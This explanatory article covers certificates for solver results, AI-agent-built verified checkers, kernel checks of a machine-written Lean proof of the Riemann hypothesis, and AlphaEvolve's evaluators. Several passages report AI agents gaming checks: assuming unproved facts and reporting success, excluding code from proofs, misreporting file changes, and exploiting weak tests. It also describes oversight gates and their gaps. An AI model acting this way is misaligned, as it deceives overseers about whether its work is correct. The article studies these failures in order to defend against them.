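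Without such certificates, wrong claims of optimality can go undetected. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation solvers inside a larger search and logged proofs of the results. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly reported optimality nine times on four problems. Gurobi calculates with rounded numbers, which can cause such errors. A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic also gave four wrong results, so rounding can't be the only cause.

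Writing the proofs added about 11% to the running time in the median case, but checking them took almost six times as long as solving. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) certified 121 claims that a small circuit used the fewest possible gates, with a much lower ratio. The median check took 1.9 times as long as solving, and the slowest took 440 seconds. These circuits were tiny, and the time required rose steeply on the hardest ones.

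Pandey also describes how researchers have spent 25 years shrinking a circuit used in the AES encryption standard. The current record of 88 gates came from a researcher working with OpenAI models. Anyone can test that circuit, but nobody has published a useful lower limit on the number of gates, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum.

### Arithmetic, functions and circular reasons

Inside an SMT solver such as Z3, a SAT solver treats each statement as a true-or-false variable, even if it is about numbers or functions. Given "a = b", "p(a) is true" and "p(b) is false", the SAT solver treats them as unrelated and finds no conflict. Another part of the program has to add the clause that if a equals b and p(a) is true, then p(b) is true. The SAT solver can then derive the contradiction.

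An SMT certificate must therefore justify the added clauses as well as the SAT steps. Philipp's agents extended Z3 so that it writes a reason next to each added clause. For the clause about p, the reason is that equal inputs give equal outputs. For an arithmetic clause, it is a list of multipliers, like the 5 and 1 in the bakery example. The certificate must also justify how the solver rewrote the formula before the search. Where Z3 can't yet produce a reason, it marks a gap, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one.

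Answer-set solvers take rules as input and reject answers that rest on circular support. Suppose the only rules are that Alice is trusted if Bob is, and Bob is trusted if Alice is. Trusting both would satisfy the rules, but each would be trusted only because the other is. In answer-set programming, the only valid answer is therefore that neither is trusted.

If we also require that Alice be trusted, no valid answer remains, but a SAT proof can't establish this from the rules alone, because trusting both Alice and Bob satisfies them all. The certificate needs a step that identifies Alice and Bob as a group without outside support and concludes that neither is trusted. *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues, 2019) presents a proof format with such steps. Philipp, a co-author, has now had agents build them into clingo, a widely used answer-set solver, and add proofs of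 optimality. When clingo reports a set of security measures as the cheapest, the certificate gives the set and shows that no cheaper one satisfies the rules.

### How the agents built the checkers

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that got around a proof tool while writing security software and proofs about it. When some proofs failed, the agent made the tool assume the missing facts and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proofs in many places.

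In the new system, agents write every specification, proof and line of code, mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications but does not read the code or proofs. The central specification for each checker is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. Agents write this statement and its proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every theorem.

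Before any agent implements a specification, the human reviews whether it expresses the intent, and other agents look for counterexamples. The system then freezes the specification, and software blocks the implementing agents from editing the file. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can submit evidence of a conflict but can't resolve it by weakening the specification.

For most certificate formats, the system has two checkers. Isabelle generates one directly from the formal definitions. Separate agents write a faster one in the programming language Rust and prove it correct with Verus, a program verifier. A false certificate would have to pass both. Only the chain for fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic has a single checker.

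The two checkers are not fully independent. The agents that write the Rust version copy the Isabelle definitions line by line into the Rust specification, so any mistake in those definitions ends up in both checkers. All the agents also use models from one family. Philipp acknowledges that they may make the same errors, and suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

Verus relies on Z3, the solver that the system is supposed to check, so Philipp certifies every Z3 result that Verus used to verify the three Rust checkers. Another program recomputes the last step of Verus's translation into solver queries and compares the result with the text that Z3 received.

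Before any work enters the main code, a separate agent reruns all the required checks from a clean copy, and the producing agent's own test results don't count. The checking agent rebuilds the programs, compares the resulting files bit for bit with the producing agent's, runs the tests and often writes a new counterexample.

Each program also comes with a trust manifest that lists its trusted base: every unproved assumption, every trusted file reader, the code that prints the verdict and every tool whose output nothing else checks, with a reason for each. A tool compares the assumptions in the code with the manifest and fails if they differ. An overseer can start from this list instead of 130,000 lines of code and proofs. No outside party signs the manifests yet, so a reader still depends on the system that produced them.

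### Coverage and cost

Philipp tested the SMT checkers on 20 Rust packages, for which Verus sent 3,726 queries to Z3. The system certified all the queries. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the single chain for binary arithmetic handled the other 16. The comparison with Verus's own translation also succeeded for every query.

| Code that Verus verified | Queries | Time for Verus | Time to certify and compare |
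|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example packages | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

Philipp concludes that certification takes about as long as ordinary verification. That is true of the total time, but most of the total comes from the SMT checker, which was unusually slow to verify. For the other packages together, certification took more than five times as long as verification. These times are rough because they were measured on a laptop that was doing other work. Even so, 22 minutes is little time to spend on removing a solver of half a million lines from the trusted base.

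For answer sets, Philipp ran clingo 16,015 times with 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the proof format didn't support the settings. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. Writing the proofs added about 16% to the solving time.

An earlier experiment shows that producing certificates can be harder for an agent than writing a solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver from scratch. The solver solved 7,468 benchmark problems, almost as many as Z3's 7,500. But when it tried to export proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers to the proof language Lean, only 285 of 4,169 passed. They found no false proofs. Most attempts failed because Lean's general-purpose automation stopped without a proof or ran out of time. Philipp's agents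 used a newer model, started from mature solvers and designed certificates that need no search.

### Wrong answers in solvers and checkers

Philipp found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers by comparing the new checkers with existing tools. For example, one small problem is to find a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 answered "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration. On another problem, the solving engine inside clingo reported a best cost of (1, 2) when (1, −2) was possible. None of the SMT errors affects the 3,726 certified queries, because Verus doesn't use the features that trigger them.

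Errors in proof checkers are more worrying, because people use these programs to catch solver errors. One checker, lrat-check, accepts a proof that consists of the empty clause with no hints. It therefore confirms that the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although setting y to true satisfies both. Another, drat-trim, misreads numbers written with a leading zero, so it reads 010 as 8. Pandey's 111 machine-checked refutations relied on drat-trim. This bug probably doesn't affect them, since solvers rarely write numbers that way, but Pandey had already listed the unverified checker as a weakness.

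Checkers for optimisation have had similar faults. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes a problem whose best value is 2. The standard checker accepted a forged certificate that gave the value as 1.

In one case, a solver's proof was valid but was for the wrong problem. Shah and colleagues wrote their solver, Sundance, in only 13,612 lines and designed it to produce a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. Philipp gave it a script that temporarily assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then requires x = 2. The solution is x = 2, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and answered "unsatisfiable". Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it correctly shows that x can't be both 1 and 2.

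The LRAT checker received only the solver's clauses, but Philipp's SMT checkers read the original script and allow a proof to use only the assumptions still in force. An overseer therefore has to keep the exact input file with the certificate, and the checker has to read that file instead of the solver's version.

Philipp reported the errors in five of the tools on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clingo's developers had fixed both of their errors, and Z3's developers had closed all three of their reports, two of them with a fix.

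### What the agents' own tests missed

To compare Verus's translation with Z3's input, the agents had to define formally what Verus's internal language means. Four of the six independent reviews of this definition before Philipp froze it found faults, although the agents' comparison program reported complete success throughout.

Reviewers found, among other problems, that the definition allowed unjustified axioms and confused some names. In the fourth review, they built a complete example in which a false query was accepted as both correctly translated and certified. Two trusted programs had split the same specially written name in different places, so they read different queries. The agents made both programs use the same rules, compared them on two million generated inputs, and found no disagreement. The reviewers' example is now a permanent test case that the system must reject.

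The agents' tests had missed faults elsewhere too. A reviewer made 18 small deliberate changes to the program that reads binary and floating-point queries, and the original tests missed 15 of them. Three of the missed changes could have led the system to accept a false claim, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. In an early version of the LRAT checker, formal verification covered the decision to accept or reject a proof but not the printed verdict, so a copy altered to print "verified" for every rejected proof still passed.

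The reviewers were also AI agents, and they couldn't see each other's output. Philipp can't tell whether the faults were honest mistakes or attempts to pass the checks with less effort, and one project isn't enough to show how often either happens. The reviews were probably effective because the reviewers' task was to get a false claim accepted, while the agents' own tests mostly confirmed that correct inputs passed.

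Philipp then tested the gates by submitting work with deliberate defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary software around them, which protects specifications and enforces the process, had six gaps. The agents closed them, and a repeat of the same tests found none open, although new kinds of defect could still get through. This software also runs under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might succeed. In one test, an agent reported that it had created nothing when it had changed the code, which is a good reason to inspect the files and ignore the report.

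### What remains trusted

Freezing a specification stops an agent from weakening it but doesn't correct errors already in it. The human must review about 5,100 lines of specifications, including the copies for the Rust checkers. Errors in specifications are hard to spot even for small programs. In Philipp's earlier project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because no specification covered the order of the fields. The fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with other software.

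For mathematical problems, Szeider narrows this gap by having Lean also check the translation from the problem statement into clauses. A reader then has to trust only that the statement expresses the intended problem. A business request has no exact statement to start from, so someone still has to judge whether its formalization matches what was asked.

The perfect score on 3,726 queries is also weak evidence that the certificate format would cover other people's software. Nine of the 17 example packages came from a Verus tutorial that Philipp had written earlier. An agent wrote the other eight to survey Verus's features before the agents designed the format. Three further packages are the checkers themselves. Philipp therefore claims only that the format covers the code it was built for. Queries that use text strings, for example, come back as "not certified".

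More than 7,000 lines of code for reading files and running the checkers remain trusted, and no human has read them. Most of the file readers have a second version for comparison, but the one for binary and floating-point queries does not, and its tests missed 15 of 18 changes. Most of Verus's translation from Rust is also trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus approve a program that violates its specification. In each case, Verus sends Z3 the wrong query, Z3 answers it correctly, and the system certifies the answer.

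## Verifying the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A famous conjecture, unlike a business request, has an exact statement, and this one takes up one line of code. The proof takes up about 17 million lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The code came with a four-page note but no paper. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish.

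Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part ½.

No referee could read 17 million lines. But Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, the proof language from the earlier cases, so computers could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's community library of mathematics.)

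### How Lean checks a proof

Humans and AIs usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. A tactic may run a long search or calculation, but it has to produce a fully spelled-out proof in which every step applies one of Lean's fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. If the kernel works correctly, a faulty tactic can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. The spelled-out proof plays the same role as the LRAT certificates that solvers write.

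Besides its rules, Lean has three standard axioms, all of which are used in ordinary mathematics. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians merge equivalent objects into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Authors can also declare their own axioms. If someone declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proved" it in one line, the kernel would accept the proof, because the theorem follows from the axiom. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean records that as an axiom too. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

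Lean code can run any command on the machine that compiles it, so a malicious proof could tamper with the checking tools before they check anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed like deliberately malicious ones, and recommends the strictest checks for both.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid? The communities answer them one by one in their certification.

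### Is the statement right?

Buzzard offers a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n,

if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the definition covered only exponents divisible by 4, for example, the statement would follow from an argument Fermat himself gave, and a proof of it would pass every later check.

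Spotting such mistakes is harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones. Buzzard writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is decent evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is poor evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

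The Riemann hypothesis is a much better case, because experts had written and vetted Mathlib's statement before the proof existed. It covers every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this statement by removing one condition at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A Lean function needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 at that point. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because it isn't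 0, Lean can prove that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent.

The statement also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote that definition, describe several tests of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They proved in Lean that ζ(2) = π²/6, that the function satisfies Euler's formula linking it to the primes, and that it has the known symmetry between s and 1 − s. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass all three tests.

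Alpöge's release proves four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The three extensions use statements from the release itself, which had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. Two of them cover only points whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. *The Twenty Lines* shows that including points with real part 0 would make both statements false, because some L-functions have zeros there. All five statements total about twenty lines, which a mathematician can read in a few minutes.

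### Lean code that leaves out the main theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, around 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were incomplete.

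Some Lean code accompanies 45% of the 722 papers (about 325), and 38 of the 290 theorems (about 13%) have code that lacks the main result. Neither figure gives the share of the release that Lean has confirmed. A paper counts towards the 45% even if its code proves only one intermediate result, and the other 252 or so theorems still had to pass the remaining tests. Nobody had run those tests systematically at the time of writing by Buzzard, who saw no reason to expect failures. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

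Careful authors make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The narration gap therefore occurs with proof checkers as well as solvers.

### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a project, it runs the tactics and sends the resulting proofs to the kernel. The largest projects take a lot of computing power to compile. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it deleted files, and the computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard would not comment on the proof until it compiled. It did so on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes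 of memory.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted results as they came in. All 175,187 modules (Lean files) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Another Lean library about the hypothesis is even larger. According to Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), it has 240 million lines, took more than 240,000 processor-hours to build, and confirms the hypothesis only up to a height of 10⁸.

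Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte. This check guards against an altered library that gives the zeta function an easier definition under the same name. Dozens of people compiled the project themselves and got the same exported proof, a single file with every step spelled out. The export is a better basis for comparison than the compiled files because, as Maier notes, one module compiles slightly differently each time, although the proof stays the same.

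The axiom audit found that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that nothing outside Lean's own core declares any axiom. An overseer should record the Lean version with such an audit, because the list of axioms can change between versions even when the file does not. *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists three, because the newer version finds a different proof of a small fact about whole numbers.

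### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean project can compile and end with a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` but prove something else. Lean lets authors change notation, so a line that looks exactly like Mathlib's statement could mean something different inside the project.

Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator to rule this out. Someone other than the proof's author writes a challenge file, which contains the statement without a proof and imports only trusted libraries. According to the tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator compiles the untrusted project in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it then compares the exported theorem with the challenge and runs the kernels.

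The checkers read the export as data and never execute it. Malicious code in the original files could do damage while Lean compiles them, but it cannot run during the later checks.

The Lean community wrote the challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis. Its export is 350 megabytes because it includes the Mathlib definitions that the five statements depend on. Sutherland's copy had the same hash as one from a separate community project, so both groups were testing against the same statements. Two independently written tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a newer checker called con-leche, found that all five theorems matched the challenge.

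The match applies to one version of Mathlib. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, using a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two versions and found that the main definitions were identical but some of the underlying ones had changed. He said nobody had formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent. The risk that they aren't is small, since Mathlib's maintainers change such definitions routinely, but an archive still needs to include the version of Mathlib as well as the proof.

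### Is the proof valid?

The last question is whether every step follows Lean's rules. The kernel checks proofs during compilation, but code in the project could add a theorem to the compiled files without sending it to the kernel. Sutherland therefore ran the checks again with separate programs. The table gives the status of these checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it read | Outcome | Time |
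|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | The export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted, five of them on a second run | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
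| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The export | Declined | None given |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | The export | No verdict yet | Still running |

The five modules that needed a second run contain long calculations that exceeded lean4lean's step limit, which keeps the program from running forever. The program had found no errors in them before it stopped. Sutherland raised the limit, and all five passed. Raising it is legitimate because it gives the program more time without changing the rules for accepting a proof step. Sutherland published the logs of the timeouts and of the reruns with their new settings, so others can confirm that nothing else changed.

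The older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped with exit code 2, meaning no verdict, because they don't support one kind of data type that the proof uses. A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that breaks a rule, and no checker found one here. An overseer's software needs to treat "accepted", "rejected" and "no verdict" as separate outcomes. Counting every nonzero exit code as a rejection would have raised a false alarm in this case, and skipping checkers that reached no verdict could lead the software to report success when no checker had accepted the proof.

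Lean's own kernels were slow to check the export because they use only one thread. Maier reports that they still had not finished checking it on the morning of 22 November, the day after the certification. The certification lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export, but this may refer to the replay of the compiled modules, which had finished. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels, including both of Lean's, accepted the shorter proof on 26 November after a five-hour run.

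Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had also checked the original proof, starting from Alpöge's archive. The compilation, the axiom audit, the replay and nanoda all finished without errors on 21 November.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a model from the company that produced the proof also operated the checkers. This would be a serious weakness if readers had to rely on the agent's report alone, but both mathematicians published their output. Rubinstein also published the scripts, and Sutherland published the export with its hash. Anyone with 50 gigabytes of memory and a machine like Sutherland's can download the export and run con-leche in under four minutes.

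### Bugs in the kernels

Several kernels are necessary because Lean's own kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd.

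De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it dropped any parameters that the type's contents never used, and so never checked them. The proof used an ill-formed expression as one of these parameters to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

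The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. An unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed, made that version accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code.

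Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded sceptically in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel, and he compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately looking for mistakes, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people have actually submitted. But the results show that a second kernel can block attacks that the first one lets through.

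Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text string, which made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear in the editor with the blue marks that normally mean "checked". The last stable version with this fault is 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The fault doesn't cast much doubt on the result, because nanoda is written in Rust and con-leche was compatible with Lean 4.36.0, the newer version that Sutherland recommends for building con-leche.

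Lean's developers responded by making rechecking routine. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

Con-leche, one of the four, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking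 algorithm. If Lean's compiler has a fault, Rust's is unlikely to have the same one.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people had begun to worry that AI agents might look for a kernel bug when they found the real proof too hard. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent do this in Lean without being told to. But Philipp's agent took a similar shortcut when it made a proof tool assume the facts it couldn't prove. The extra checks also take little time, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

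Checking proofs with external kernels may take much more computation as the proofs grow. The unpacked export of the Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and the full comparison needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current approach to external kernels doesn't scale to that size.

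### What agreement among kernels establishes

If the Riemann proof contains an invalid step, every kernel that accepted the proof wrongly accepted that step. The false Collatz proof had to pass two kernels, one of them out of date. The Riemann proof passed current versions of several kernels, after people and AI systems had spent months looking for bugs in them.

The kernels provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and lean4lean copies parts of the official kernel. The official kernel also checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in the official kernel could undermine that proof. Nanoda and con-leche read the same export, so a fault in the export program could affect both. It wouldn't affect leanchecker and lean4lean, which read the compiled files.

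All the kernels also implement the same logic, so if Lean's rules were contradictory, even perfectly written kernels could all accept a false theorem. Con-leche's consistency proof is the main evidence that the rules are not contradictory, and more kernels without such a proof would add nothing to that evidence. The Lean Language Reference lists other assumptions that remain after a full Comparator run, including that the sandbox is secure and that the challenge file means what its readers think it means.

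The shorter proof also helps, because a trick hidden in the 17 million lines would have had to survive the rewrite into 76,000. But the same company's staff and model adapted it from the original, so it isn't an independent reproduction. Together, the checks make an invalid proof very unlikely. Maier quotes Sutherland telling Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" is "approximately zero". Checking the theorem's statement depends most on human judgement, and the statement is short enough for many people to read.

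### A proof that nobody could explain

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they hold if it is true, even if nobody understands the proof. But mathematicians who want to use the proof's new methods on other problems do need to understand it. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of it, and Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody could explain it from end to end.

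*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, outlines the main argument. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. For any small ε > 0, the proof constructs sums that stay below x^(1/2+9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would eventually make such a sum exceed the bound, so no such zero exists. The function's symmetry between s and 1 − s then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½, so all nontrivial zeros have real part ½.

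Rubinstein has drafted a longer explanation with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs.

The kernels' acceptance of the Lean proof doesn't show that explanations like these are correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the code compiles. The theorem in Lean can still be correct, but the written proof may contain an error that is absent from the Lean code. Bastounis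 and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect general translator, though people can still check a particular text carefully.

Alpöge's release had no written proof that could differ from the Lean code, but any written proof added later could. The illustrated guide partly addresses this by linking each step to the Lean source. Its makers also extracted the step from the bound on prime sums to the Riemann hypothesis as a separate theorem, with the bound as an explicit assumption, and two kernels accepted it. A mathematician can study this step without understanding how the millions of other lines prove the bound.

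## Programs that an agent improves against an automatic test

Lean's kernels check a proof after its author has finished it. Some agents instead run an automatic test after every change to a program and keep the changes that raise its score. This makes a weak test much more dangerous, because a search through thousands of programs will probably find any flaw, and the programs that benefit from it will then score highest.

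Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-documented system of this kind. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test called `evaluate`, which returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

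1. It picks a program from its database and asks a language model for an edit, showing the model some earlier programs and their scores.
2. It applies the edit and runs the new program.
3. It scores the result with `evaluate`.
4. It adds the program and its score to the database, where high scorers are more likely to become starting points for later edits.

In much of the mathematical work, the agent improves a program that searches for the answer. The program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The evolved search programs were hard to interpret, but a mathematician can study the object that a search produces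 without understanding the search.

Writing `evaluate` formalizes the problem, like writing the bakery's constraints for a solver, and it can go wrong in the same ways. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

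### Rounding errors and gaps between sample points

Many tests calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers store with a fixed number of binary digits. The usual format holds about 16 decimal digits and rounds off the rest. At 10¹⁶, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

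Suppose an object is valid only if its numbers add up to zero, and a candidate consists of 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶. The candidate is invalid because the true sum is 1, but a test that adds the numbers from left to right rounds away the 1, gets 0 and accepts the candidate. The language model can propose such a candidate without using any information about rounding, and the loop will keep it because it scores well.

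Tests that check a function only at selected points have a similar weakness. Say a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the test tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.01 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them it drops to −0.99, and it is negative on more than 90% of the interval. A finer grid would catch this function, but another function could dip between the new points. To rule that out, the test needs a limit on how steep the function can be. If the slope never exceeds 10π, as here, about 1,600 evenly spaced points are enough. A function with that slope limit that is at least 0.01 at every one of them can't be negative anywhere.

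Georgiev and colleagues ran into this kind of problem in their first experiment, which concerned how much a function can overlap with all of its copies shifted by distances from 0 to 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the test estimated the integrals numerically. The system "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", they write, by proposing a highly irregular function whose integrals the test estimated badly. The error was easy to notice because the scores exceeded 0.411, an upper limit that mathematicians had already proved.

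A coarse grid can make a function look better than it is when the goal is a small maximum, because the largest value at the sample points can fall below the true maximum but can't exceed it. When the goal is a large maximum, a coarse grid can't overstate the result, since the true maximum is at least as large as the sampled value. One of the 67 problems asks for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 whose size stays small everywhere on a circle, so Georgiev and colleagues rechecked the finished polynomials on finer grids.

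### Stronger tests

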